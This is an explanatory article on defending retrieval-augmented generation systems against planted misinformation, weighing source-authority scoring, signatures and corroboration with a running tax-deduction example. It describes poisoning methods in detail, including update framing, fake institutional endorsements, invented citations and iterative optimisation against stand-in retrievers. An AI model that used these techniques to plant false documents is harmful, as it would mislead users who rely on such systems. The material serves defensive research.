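# Source authority and corroboration as defences against planted misinformation in retrieval systems

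## How retrieval systems answer questions and where an attacker can intervene

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for those closest to a question, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search function do this with the open web, and companies and government agencies run similar systems on their own files. RAG gives a model access to material that is newer or more specialised than its training data, but it also gives anyone who can write to the collection some influence over the answers. Researchers call a document poisoned if an attacker has planted or altered it to make the system give an answer the attacker chose. One family of defences borrows from ordinary fact-checking by checking who published a claim, whether an official source contradicts it, and how many other documents agree with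 it.

In October 2024, the US tax agency announced that a single person could subtract a standard deduction of $15,000 from taxable income for the tax year 2025 (IRS, 2024). Suppose a taxpayer asks a RAG system for this figure in the weeks after the announcement, and the system retrieves ten passages. Six give $15,000, but an attacker planted the other four, which give $15,500. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposal for protecting government question-answering systems, used the same two figures as an example of a subtle attack, because a $500 difference is too small to look absurd but large enough to make a tax return wrong.

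### From document to answer

Before users ask any questions, the operator or a web crawler collects documents, extracts their text and splits it into passages, a stage called ingestion. Extraction is a weak point because files can contain hidden layers and zero-width characters that no human reader would notice but the software still loads. Patil's design removes them first.

Next comes embedding. An encoder, which is a neural network, converts each passage into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers, in such a way that texts on the same subject end up close together. When a question arrives, the system converts it too. The retriever then scores every passage *d* against the question *q*:

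score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*d*))

Here *E* is the encoder and sim is the embedding similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors or their dot product. The retriever keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. Many experiments set *k* to 5, while the tax example uses 10. On the web, a search engine retrieves the pages, and its ranking also uses signals such as links to a page.

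Some systems then rerank the shortlist. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A retriever is fast because it compares precomputed vectors. A reranker, often a language model, processes the question and a passage together, which takes longer but ranks the passages more precisely.

Finally, the language model receives the question, the *k* passages and the operator's instructions, and generates the answer. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that models often follow the passages even when they contradict what the model learned in training, provided the text is coherent and sounds authoritative. Operators want this behaviour, because a model whose training ended before October 2024 could not otherwise arrive at $15,000. But the same tendency can lead the model to include a planted $15,500 in its answer.

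### Relevance and truth

The scoring formula does not measure whether a passage is true. A retriever represents two passages from the tax example almost identically if they differ only in the figure. Patil changed single numbers in existing passages and measured a mean similarity of 0.9964 between the originals and the altered copies, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models a question such as who owns over 15% of a company, along with two answers that were identical except for the number, 20% in one and 5% in the other. They then checked which answer each model placed closer to the question. The models were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and with four-digit whole numbers they did no better than guessing. The tax question is harder still, because it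 contains no number to compare with those in a passage.

Retrievers also miss other kinds of factual error. Wu and colleagues used a benchmark in which one of four sentences is true and each of the others contains a small mistake. Retrievers typically picked the true sentence 25–35% of the time, against 25% for chance. The language models they were built from scored 60–70%, so training for search seems to have eroded knowledge. Rerankers did better in some cases but stayed well below their base models. When GPT-4.1 reworded the true sentences to share less vocabulary with the question, one retriever and one reranker still picked the true sentence in only about 30% of the items they had previously got right. Retrievers are not trained to tell true from false, so nobody should treat their rankings as a check on truth.

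Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that eight retrievers score a passage higher when it names an answer that the retriever's own network rates as likely, even if the passage states the wrong relation. This favours the familiar answer, which is often true, but for a tax figure that changes every year, the familiar answer may well be last year's.

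### What an attacker may be able to do

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker first intervenes. It places poisoning before retrieval, where a planted document can keep affecting answers across many sessions. In much of this research, the attacker has no access to the model, the retriever or the other documents, only a target question, a chosen wrong answer and some way of writing to the collection. How well the defences work depends heavily on how the attacker can write to the collection.

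An attacker's most limited ability is to add a document of their own. On the open web, anyone can do this by putting up a site or editing an encyclopedia article. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Reaching the top ten results is harder. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that two decades of work against search manipulation have made the high positions hard to capture, and it assumes an attacker who controls only a few of the *k* results. Planted pages do still turn up in live AI search, however. A private document store has fewer ways in: uploaded files, public comments and material imported from third parties.

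Forging an origin means making a document look like someone else's, for example by using the IRS's name in the text, a lookalike web address or a false signature. It can work on the web wherever a system judges authority from the page itself. It should fail in a private store that verifies cryptographic signatures. In Patil's experiment, forged documents succeeded on 8.0% of questions with no defence and on none with a signature check. The experiment was small, with 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 questions, and it used simulated signatures.

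An attacker who publishes under a valid credential passes the signature check. The danger is greatest in private stores, where one dishonest employee or stolen account is enough, but a hijacked official website would have the same effect on the web. Signature checking alone left Patil's insider attacks at 8.0%, the same as without it.

An attacker can also edit a document already in the index, which is harder to notice than adding a new one. Public and internal wikis allow such edits, but elsewhere the attacker needs write access to someone else's page. Patil altered single numbers in 20 indexed documents and succeeded 17.5% of the time against RAGShield's full set of defences, because the content checks examined only newly added documents.

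One party may also control several identities, such as domains, accounts or apparently separate authors. The security literature calls these Sybil identities. They are easy to create on the web, but inside an organisation an account usually belongs to a known person, so an insider who wants to plant several documents has to steal accounts, find accomplices or file the documents under one name. Collusion is the use of several poisoned documents written to support the same false claim, as with the four $15,500 passages.

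### Three checks and two error rates

An authority check weighs a passage by its origin, which may be judged by the type of publisher, a verified signature or search rank. Patil's scale runs from 1.0 for the Federal Register and the US Code down to 0.1 for unsigned documents, while Shen and colleagues use search rank. For the tax question, such a check could let one IRS page outweigh four unknown blogs. The check depends on a signal that is hard to fake and an authority that is up to date.

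A contradiction check compares a passage with a source that the operator already trusts. It often uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a model judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The IRS announcement contradicts any passage that gives $15,500 as the deduction, whoever published it, so this check can catch a false passage even from an insider with a valid signature. The check needs a trust anchor, meaning a source that the attacker cannot write to, so it does not work if no official document covers the question or if the attacker has edited the one that does.

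A corroboration check scores a claim by counting how many other documents or sources agree with it. It needs no official source, so it is useful for the many questions that have none. Shen and colleagues look for the largest group of retrieved documents that don't contradict one another. In the tax example, that group has six members, and the check selects $15,000. If the attacker had planted six passages instead of four, the same rule would have selected $15,500, so the protection depends on how hard it is to plant two more passages.

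Researchers score attacks and defences with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. If an attacker targets 200 tax questions and the system repeats the planted figure on 90, the rate is 45%. If a check cuts the 90 to 10, the rate falls to 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that a check wrongly flags or removes. A check that flags 300 of 10,000 legitimate documents has a rate of only 3%, but if the collection contains just 10 poisoned documents and the check catches them all, 300 of its 310 alarms are false. Neither rate alone is enough to judge a check, since one that removed every document would bring the attack success rate to zero.

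Many papers count an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's string, even when the answer mentions the false figure, such as $15,500, only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the difference this makes with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 questions, with one planted passage per question. By string matching, the attack succeeded 60 times both with and without TrustRAG, a filtering defence. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the attack succeeded 35 times without the defence and 11 times with it.

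### PoisonedRAG and its successors

PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2024) set the pattern for this research. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it and, once retrieved, lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. They tested 100 questions on each of three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, planting five texts per question. Across the three collections, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions with PaLM 2, and on 97%, 93% and 92% with GPT-4.

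Out of millions of passages, the retriever passed only five to the model, and 89–100% of those were planted, so the model had almost no true passages to work from. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack on five standard question sets and found that it succeeded 62–91% of the time. When they added many correct texts about each question to the collections, the success rate fell to 3–11%, which suggests that these results depend heavily on how researchers build the test.

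Later attacks used fewer but more persuasive documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single text can be enough if it presents the correct answer as out of date. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added invented events to explain why the answer had changed and a list of institutions that supposedly endorse the new one, so that one document imitates a consensus. Its success rates were 61–91% on Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, but the collections were small, and one had only about 120 genuine passages.

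Newer models are still vulnerable. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five single-document attacks on eight models. On GPT-5.5, a plain false statement in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 30–46% of questions, depending on the question set, and a false statement framed as an update succeeded on 69–91%. On GPT-5.2, the update framing came second to a blunter injection, which succeeded on 91–99%. These figures are based on string matching, so some answers counted as successes may have mentioned the false claim only to reject it. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also found that results varied widely between models. Planted text manipulated the output in 7 of 15 scenarios for GPT-5.3, 9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to rank GPT-5.3 against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

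The update framing is especially difficult for defenders because genuine updates take the same form. By October 2025, the $15,000 figure was out of date because a new law had raised the 2025 deduction for single filers to $15,750 (IRS, 2025). The agency's earlier announcement now carries a notice that it is historical. A system that kept answering $15,000 would have given taxpayers the wrong figure, even with an authentic IRS page and any number of articles supporting it.

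## Ranking documents by the authority of their source

To rank documents by authority, a system has to score each document's source numerically and combine that score with the document's similarity to the question.

### Scoring a source

The simplest method sorts publishers into types and gives each type a fixed weight. Researchers call this weight a prior because the operator sets it before anyone examines the document's claims. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) set the following priors for health information by hand, based on general assumptions about which kinds of source are reliable.

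| Source type | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Programs usually judge the authority of a web document by its address. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence for systems that write long answers, matches the address against name fragments and domain endings and assigns a weight between 0.20 and 0.90. If a passage has no address, *MIRAGE* searches the text for one, which is risky because whoever wrote the text chose the addresses in it. Matching on fragments can also give a high weight to an address that merely contains a trusted name.

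Some systems look up each domain in published ratings instead. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes an entry to TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The entry used a dataset that combined several such ratings, including those of the company NewsGuard. One of its filters kept only the three best relevant documents from domains rated 0.7 or higher.

Links, one of the signals behind search rank, offer a way to score documents whose publishers nobody has rated. Google's original PageRank algorithm gave a web page a high score if many pages linked to it, and links from high-scoring pages counted for more. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, applied PageRank to reports on hacking groups and malware. Such reports rarely cite one another, so a language model, Gemma 2 27B, compared pairs of documents on similar subjects and estimated how far the later one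 continued the discussion in the earlier one. Its estimate, between 0 and 1, became the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier. The authority *a* of a document *d* is then

*a*(*d*) = (1 − β)/*n* + β Σ *a*(*c*) · *w*(*c*, *d*)/*W*(*c*)

The sum runs over every document *c* that links to *d*. *w*(*c*, *d*) is the weight of that link, *W*(*c*) is the total weight of all links leaving *c*, *n* is the number of documents and β is 0.85. A document therefore scores well if high-scoring documents build on it. Where dates and authors are available, the method also lowers the score of old reports and raises that of authors whose earlier work scored well.

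The system takes the 2*k* documents most similar to the question and keeps the *k* with the highest authority scores. Jia and colleagues tested this on a standard question set with one to five planted documents per question, and accuracy improved by about 10–15% in most cases. In a smaller demonstration, a planted blog post described a malicious web domain as harmless. The model repeated the claim when the system didn't use authority scores, but answered that it had no reliable information when it did.

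The method works because a newly planted page has few links pointing to it. However, Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the scores. An attacker who knew about them could plant more pages that continue the first page's discussion to raise its authority. Jia and colleagues also found that Gemma sometimes linked honest documents to planted ones, largely because the planted ones contained much accurate information.

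### Combining authority with similarity

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply the similarity by the prior λ for the document's source type *s*:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

Suppose a blog post has a similarity of 0.90 to a health question and a peer-reviewed page has 0.60. The blog ranks first on similarity alone. With the priors, the blog scores 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 and the peer-reviewed page scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, so the order reverses. Even a blog with the maximum similarity of 1 would score only 0.50. But if the program misclassifies the blog as a peer-reviewed journal, the blog scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 and ranks first by 0.285, close to its lead of 0.30 without priors.

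They tested the rule on 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading medical claims and were labelled AI-generated or user-generated. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, applied the priors and kept the top five. The share of relevant documents among those five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The priors don't depend on a document's topic, so the gain probably occurred because relevant documents in this collection tended to come from highly rated sources.

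The share of false documents fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two, and every question still had at least one false document in its top five. The two increases seem to have occurred because the priors also pushed down genuine documents from low-rated sources, which made room for false ones. The main test favoured the priors because every false document was correctly labelled as coming from a low-rated source. When false documents carried the label of a better source, the priors suppressed them less well. The study measured only retrieval, so it gives no attack success rate.

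For four of the questions, they also varied the gap between the highest and lowest prior. A gap of 0.25 raised the share of relevant documents only from 0.50 to 0.55, or one extra document out of 20. A gap of 0.65, as in the table, raised it to 0.80, as did a gap of 0.89. The priors therefore have to differ a good deal to change the results much. The comparison measured relevance, not how many false documents got through, so it doesn't show which gap protects best.

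Patil uses a similar formula with an adjustable exponent:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × τ(*d*)^α

The trust tier τ ranges from 1.0 to 0.1. Agency publications, such as those of the IRS, are assigned 0.8, audit reports and memos between agencies 0.6, public comments 0.3, and unsigned documents 0.1. The exponent α controls how much the tier matters. At α = 0, only similarity counts. At α = 1, an unsigned page that gives the false $15,500 deduction with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.095, while an IRS page with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.48. At α = 0.2, the false page ranks higher, with a score of 0.60 against 0.57 for the IRS page.

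For sensitive topics, Patil adds a minimum tier of 0.8 for legal and medical questions and 0.6 for financial ones. Nobody has shown how much the weighting contributes. The full set of defences stopped every attack in this comparison at every α from 0 to 3, including 0, where the tiers have no effect on the ranking. The formula also gives no basis for choosing between an IRS page with the original $15,000 and one with the later $15,750, because both belong to the same tier.

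Another option is to add the trust value instead of multiplying by it. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, studied this in Aegis, a program that stores an AI agent's past conversations and retrieves them when they become relevant. Aegis gives each stored memory a trust value according to the channel it came through, with 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

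score = *w*ₛ · sim + *w*ₜ · τ

At the default weights, *w*ₛ = 0.60 and *w*ₜ = 0.15, the trust term adds 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 more to a trusted memory's score than to an untrusted one's. An untrusted memory can make up the difference if its similarity is 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 higher. Karunanidhi planted three plainly worded false memories for each of 120 questions, and because they reused the question's wording, their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy when answering from the retrieved memories fell from 85% to 30% without the trust term. With the term, it was 32%, a difference that could easily be chance.

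Raising *w*ₜ to 0.35 and lowering *w*ₛ to 0.45 brought accuracy up to 48%. At these weights, an untrusted memory needs a similarity advantage of 0.544 to outrank a trusted one. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so no untrusted memory can outrank a trusted one with a similarity of about 0.5 or more. The trust term, which had no measurable effect at the earlier weights, now shut out untrusted memories altogether. Karunanidhi argues that no setting in between would work, because the advantage an attacker can gain by imitating the question is about as large as the normal spread in similarity between genuine memories. This argument rests on arithmetic, since the experiment tested only two settings.

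### Signatures and the provenance bound

All these formulas depend on knowing where a document came from, which a digital signature can establish. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if any character does, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact text.

In Patil's design, every document arrives with a record containing its hash, a source identifier, the trust tier, the key's fingerprint, the time and a signature. The system checks the record at ingestion and rejects documents with an invalid signature. The signature covers the hash, the identifier and the time but not the trust tier, so an operator would need to look up the tier in its own records instead of using the one supplied with the document.

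Patil also gives a bound on how often an attacker without a valid key can succeed:

ASR ≤ (1 − *p*) × ASR₀

ASR is the attack success rate with the signature check, ASR₀ is the rate without any defence, and *p* is the share of documents in the collection that carry valid signatures. The proof relies on the standard assumption that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. The system then rejects every forged document, so any poison must be among the unsigned documents, which make up 1 − *p* of the collection. If 90% of the documents are signed and the undefended attack succeeds on 97% of questions, the bound is 9.7%. If all documents are signed, the bound is zero.

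The bound is sound for a fully signed collection, but its proportional part assumes that poison confined to a tenth of the collection succeeds a tenth as often. This is not necessarily true, because a retriever picks the passages most similar to the question, however small a share of the collection they come from. If the unsigned tenth accepted new documents, the five texts per question that Zou and colleagues planted would easily fit there. The bound needs a further assumption, such as that the unsigned documents are relevant to only a tenth of the targeted questions. An operator with a partly signed collection should therefore not rely on the 9.7%.

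Few collections are close to fully signed. The US Government Publishing Office signs Federal Register documents, but Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing system. As a stopgap, the design lets a system confirm a document's web address over a secure connection, but caps the document's trust at 0.5. Patil did not build this part, and the cap is below the 0.6 minimum for financial questions, so the system could not use a genuine IRS page verified only by its address to answer the tax question.

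A signature proves origin and integrity, but a publisher can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. C2PA (2025), the coalition behind a widely used standard for signing media files, says its credentials show that nobody has tampered with a file's recorded history and that the signer's certificate traces back to an approved list, but do not certify that the record is true.

In September 2025, for example, Adam Horshack exploited a flaw in the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid authenticity signature on a fake picture he had generated of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon paused the signing service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.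 Honest photographers therefore lost their credentials too.

Insiders with valid keys exploit the same limit, and an AI agent can raise the authority of a false claim without anyone stealing a key. Suppose the agent reads a blog that gives the deduction as $15,500 and saves a summary in the company's files. If the system treats the summary as an internal document, the blog's claim moves up several tiers. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes preventing this by fixing a text's authority when it first enters the system, according to where it came from, so that later summaries keep the authority of the original.

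Some systems merge several signals into one score. In *RAG-H*, Ceraku combined signature checks, format checks and the reputation of the source to decide which cybersecurity reports to admit, then used support from other documents to rank them. In a collection where 90 of 300 documents were poisoned, the median share of poisoned documents in the top five fell only from about 0.6 to 0.4. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, accuracy was also lower with the defences, even on a clean collection, partly because the defended system declined to answer when its evidence was weak and the test counted that as an error.

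### Impersonated and captured publishers

Ordinary web pages rarely have signatures that a search system could check, so their authority usually depends on their address and appearance. Shah (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals weaponize fake news websites to steal your money* that fraudsters had copied the layout, typography and journalists' names of the Guardian and the BBC to promote fake investments. Those pages targeted human readers and would also fool a system that identified the publisher from the page itself, though not one that compared the full domain with a list of publishers' domains.

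A site can also imitate a type of publisher without copying any particular one. In October 2026, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* described a network of 37 political websites, ten of which posed as local news outlets. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, labelled its pages as news articles in the site's code, but all 16 of its stories were about one candidate for Congress. A program that relied on this label would have put the site in the news category, which has a prior of 0.75 in the health table.

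NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about the candidates. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, and 17 of those cited one of the supposed local outlets. Gemini and Google's search results cited none of the sites. NPR asked each question only once. The articles linked to real sources for many of their claims, so the test showed that ChatGPT accepted sites that disguised their origin, but did not show that it repeated falsehoods. Waldman (2025) reports in *How to Solve AI’s Community News Problem* that state propaganda networks use the same disguise to spread invented stories, and that NewsGuard found leading chatbots regularly repeat them.

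Checking the domain does not help if the domain has changed hands. The CU Independent, a student newspaper in Colorado, moved to a new web address in 2024 and lost control of the old one. Someone bought the old domain for around $26,000, and the site soon reappeared under the newspaper's name and logo with what looked like AI-generated articles on celebrities and house-moving firms. The Washington Post's *College paper fights to stop AI slop website from stealing its identity* reported that the students had to raise about $1,500 to file a complaint. A list that rated the old address highly would give the new owner the same rating until somebody updated it. A link-based score could also be too high, because other sites would still link to the old address.

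Buyers can also take over a publisher that is still running. A company bought legitimate news sites and flooded them with AI-generated articles, according to a report by the website Futurism cited in the Canadian Press article *AI ‘journalists’ start to appear in Canada*.

False material can appear even on a reputable site with honest owners. Canadian news outlets removed articles by "Daniel Robson" after learning that he was apparently not a real person. Türkiye Today, which investigated the persona, concluded that its purpose seemed to be to attack Moroccan dissidents, the Canadian Press reported. A domain-wide rating would have given those articles the same weight as work by the outlets' own staff. The same applies to comment sections, user pages and uploaded files on government or university sites, where outsiders can publish under a trusted address.

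### The cost to little-known sources

A rule that keeps out unknown sources excludes experts as well as attackers. With the health priors, a page from an unknown publisher cannot score above 0.35, so any peer-reviewed page with a similarity above 0.37 outranks it. "Unknown" may only mean that the program failed to identify the publisher, yet such a page ranks below a blog. With Patil's tiers and α = 1, an unsigned page cannot score above 0.1, so an IRS page with a similarity of 0.13 outranks it. The TREC entry in *From Questions to Trust Reports* gave every unlisted domain a rating of 0.0, so a new clinic or small-town newspaper would fail the 0.7 cut-off however accurate it was.

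Karunanidhi measured this drawback in a version of the memory test with no attack, where the memories holding the correct answers were labelled untrusted. Accuracy fell from 86% without the trust term to 4% with it at the higher weight, because none of those memories reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The model nearly always declined to answer rather than inventing an answer. An attacker who can get a genuine source labelled untrusted can therefore suppress it without planting any false claims.

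Link-based scores particularly disadvantage new information. The first report of a new cyberattack has no support in the collection, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives such reports low authority unless the author already has a good record. They did not measure how many legitimate reports it would suppress.

The problem is worst on subjects that few established publishers cover. When NPR asked ChatGPT about five Michigan city council candidates, ChatGPT cited a site from the political network every time. A strict filter would have removed that site but might have left little else to cite. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the same trade-off for public services. A hand-picked collection lets an operator trust its sources but leaves some questions unanswered, while open web search finds something on almost everything,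 at uneven quality.

One way to limit the damage is to cap the weight given to authority. In *MIRAGE*, moving from the least to the most trusted domain adds at most 0.35 to a claim's score, while the first independent supporting source adds 0.69. Each further source adds less, and the third adds only 0.29, so a trusted domain can still outweigh a third source.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved documents can come from untrusted sources, but has not built this. If a system retrieving ten passages for the tax question allowed three from untrusted sources, an attacker who planted four passages could get at most three of them retrieved. A small publisher with the correct figure could still get one of those three places, though passages written to match the question might well take them all.

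## How language models respond to named sources and forged credentials

The scores in the previous section are applied before the language model reads anything. Many systems lack this step and give the model a set of passages, some with a publisher's name attached, leaving it to resolve any disagreement between them. The model cannot verify a signature or look up a domain's owner while it reads, so it receives the publisher's name only as text, and whoever writes a passage can often write the name as well.

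### Which sources models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much a source's name influences language models. They needed facts that no model could have learned in training, so they took 373 fictional people, organisations, places and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible records. They also invented the sources, because the reputations of real newspapers would have affected the results. The invented sources were newspapers with typical American titles and fictional towns, government bodies such as a town's civil registry, social media handles and ordinary personal names.

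They tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw two conflicting records as tables and had to choose answer A or answer B. The researchers recorded the probability that it gave each answer, first without sources and then with each record attributed to one. The preference for A's source over B's is

preference = *P*(A | sources named) − *P*(A | no sources named)

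averaged over all the pairs. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% once A comes from a government body and B from a private person. Its preference for the government is then 12 percentage points. The subtraction removes any leaning that comes from the records themselves, and showing every pair in both orders offsets a model's habit of picking the first or the second option. The word "preference" refers only to this shift in probability, and Schuster and colleagues stress that it does not mean a model holds opinions.

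All 13 models favoured a record with a named source over one marked as having none. The overall order was government, then newspapers, with private people and social media accounts together at the bottom. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both private people and social media accounts. All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

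This order resembles the priors that operators set by hand, except that nobody chose it. Schuster and colleagues think the models learned it from human judgements in their training data. An attacker can fake any of these signals, including a follower count, by writing a few words of text.

The models rarely declined to choose. When the researchers added an option to say that the question could not be answered, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, even when no sources were named and nothing else favoured either record. Naming the sources changed this probability little for most models. Eleven of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order with the option as without it.

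Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict how it will behave. Schuster and colleagues asked every model about 15 contrasts between sources, giving 195 comparisons between stated preferences and behaviour. In 139, the stated preference had the same direction as the one the model acted on but was significantly stronger. In 38, the two were opposed. An operator who relied on a model's answers would usually overestimate how strongly it favours credible sources, and would sometimes get the direction of its preference wrong.

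### Repetition against credibility

Models prefer credible sources, but they easily lose that preference when a less credible claim appears more than once. Schuster and colleagues paired one government record with a conflicting claim from social media and varied how that claim appeared.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (points) | Claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
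| Once, credited to two accounts | 6.2 | Government |
| Twice, credited to the same account | 30.0 | Social media |
| Twice, credited to two different accounts | 33.9 | Social media |

Repeating the text without adding a second account changed the preference by 30 points, enough to reverse the order in all 13 models. Adding a second account without repeating the text changed it by about 6 points. A human fact-checker would give more weight to the second account, because a second witness adds evidence and a repeated statement does not. Models that appear to follow the majority may therefore be responding mostly to repeated text.

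Models mostly came to prefer claims with no source over attributed ones when the unsourced claims were repeated. Real collections contain a lot of repeated text, because websites copy one another and news agencies sell the same article to many outlets. These results suggest that if a retriever returned two copies of a blog post giving the deduction as $15,500 and one IRS notice giving $15,000, the model could choose the blog's figure.

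Deleting duplicates would solve the problem in this experiment, where the repeated tables were identical. Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are harder to find in realistic collections, and that removing them regardless of source would be a mistake. For instance, two agencies that publish the same figure may have checked it separately, and a filter that kept only one page would discard that corroboration.

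They also tried telling the models to assess the credibility of each source and to disregard simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original order. They then retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, using an unaltered copy of it as a reference. The copy saw each pair of conflicting records once. The model in training saw the same pair both with and without one record repeated, and learned to match the copy's answers in either case. The training minimised

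loss = 0.2 × KL(*copy*, *model without repetition*) + 0.8 × KL(*copy*, *model with repetition*)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a record appears twice.

The training examples used newspapers and private people as sources, while the test used government bodies and social media accounts, along with a prompt about credibility. In comparisons of government records with unattributed ones, training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. Repetition had a larger effect than the government's name before training, but less than half the name's effect afterwards.

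The margin was much smaller against social media accounts. Gemma's original preference for the government source over these accounts was only 3.4 points, so a repetition effect of 33.2 far outweighed it. After training, the preference was 9.1 and the repetition effect 7.2, which leaves the government source barely ahead.

Schuster and colleagues tried this remedy on one small model and do not know whether it also works on realistic documents. All 13 models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step. A current model that reasons about its sources before answering could behave differently.

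### Authority written into the text

A document can also include credentials in its own text, where they remain even if the system removes publishers' names. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that plants one false document per question. That document must compete with genuine passages that agree with one another, and the model may already have learned the right answer in training. To compete with the genuine passages, which often contain only a fragment of the answer, AuthChain covers every part of the question in one connected account. To override what the model learned in training, it adds recent dates and an endorsement from an institution relevant to the subject, so that the false claim looks newer and better supported than the training data.

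The tests used 100 questions from each of three standard sets, with five retrieved passages per question. Averaged over six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, the attack succeeded on 87%, 82% and 78% of questions in the three sets. Single documents written in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded 22–37 percentage points less often. These rates come from string matching, so they may be too high.

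The authority wording seems to have contributed a good deal. Documents with only the connected account beat earlier attacks by 10–19 points, while the complete documents beat them by 22–47. But the complete documents were also longer, which may explain part of the difference.

The CorruptRAG attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues makes a false answer seem authoritative by presenting it as a correction to the true one, which it calls out of date. This makes agreement among genuine documents less useful, because every passage that gives the true answer looks like a page nobody has updated. The date on the planted page may even be accurate, since the attacker published it recently. Tests of GPT-5.5 by Zhurekbay and colleagues showed that newer models still have this weakness.

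### Fabricated citations

*MIRAGE*, a poisoning attack by Tailun Chen and colleagues (unrelated to the defence of the same name described earlier), can add invented references to official documents. The attacker plants one document without knowing the retriever, the model or the questions users will ask. A language model rewrites a genuine document around the false claim and includes the kinds of question users might have. It then revises the draft repeatedly, based on how well the draft ranks with a stand-in retriever and how often it misleads a stand-in model.

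Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, covering biomedical research, company finances and news events. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and another model judged whether they conveyed the false claim. When the retriever returned the planted document, the attack succeeded in 78% of the biomedical trials, 96% of the finance trials and 75% of the news trials. The retriever missed the document in about a quarter of the biomedical trials, so the overall success rate there was 59%. It almost never missed it in the other two collections.

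Planted biomedical documents revised only to rank highly in search misled the model in 61% of the trials in which the retriever returned them. Revising the documents to be persuasive as well raised this to 78%, although the retriever then returned them slightly less often.

The attack weakens slowly as the collection gains correct documents. Chen and colleagues increased the number of correct documents on each biomedical question from one to five and still planted only one false document. Its success rate when retrieved fell from 78% to 63%. The retriever also returned it less often, so the rate over all trials must have been below 48%. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell much further in the similar test by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, but the two experiments differ too much to compare directly. An attacker can also plant more documents. With five planted documents against one correct one, the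 MIRAGE attack's success rate rose to 90%.

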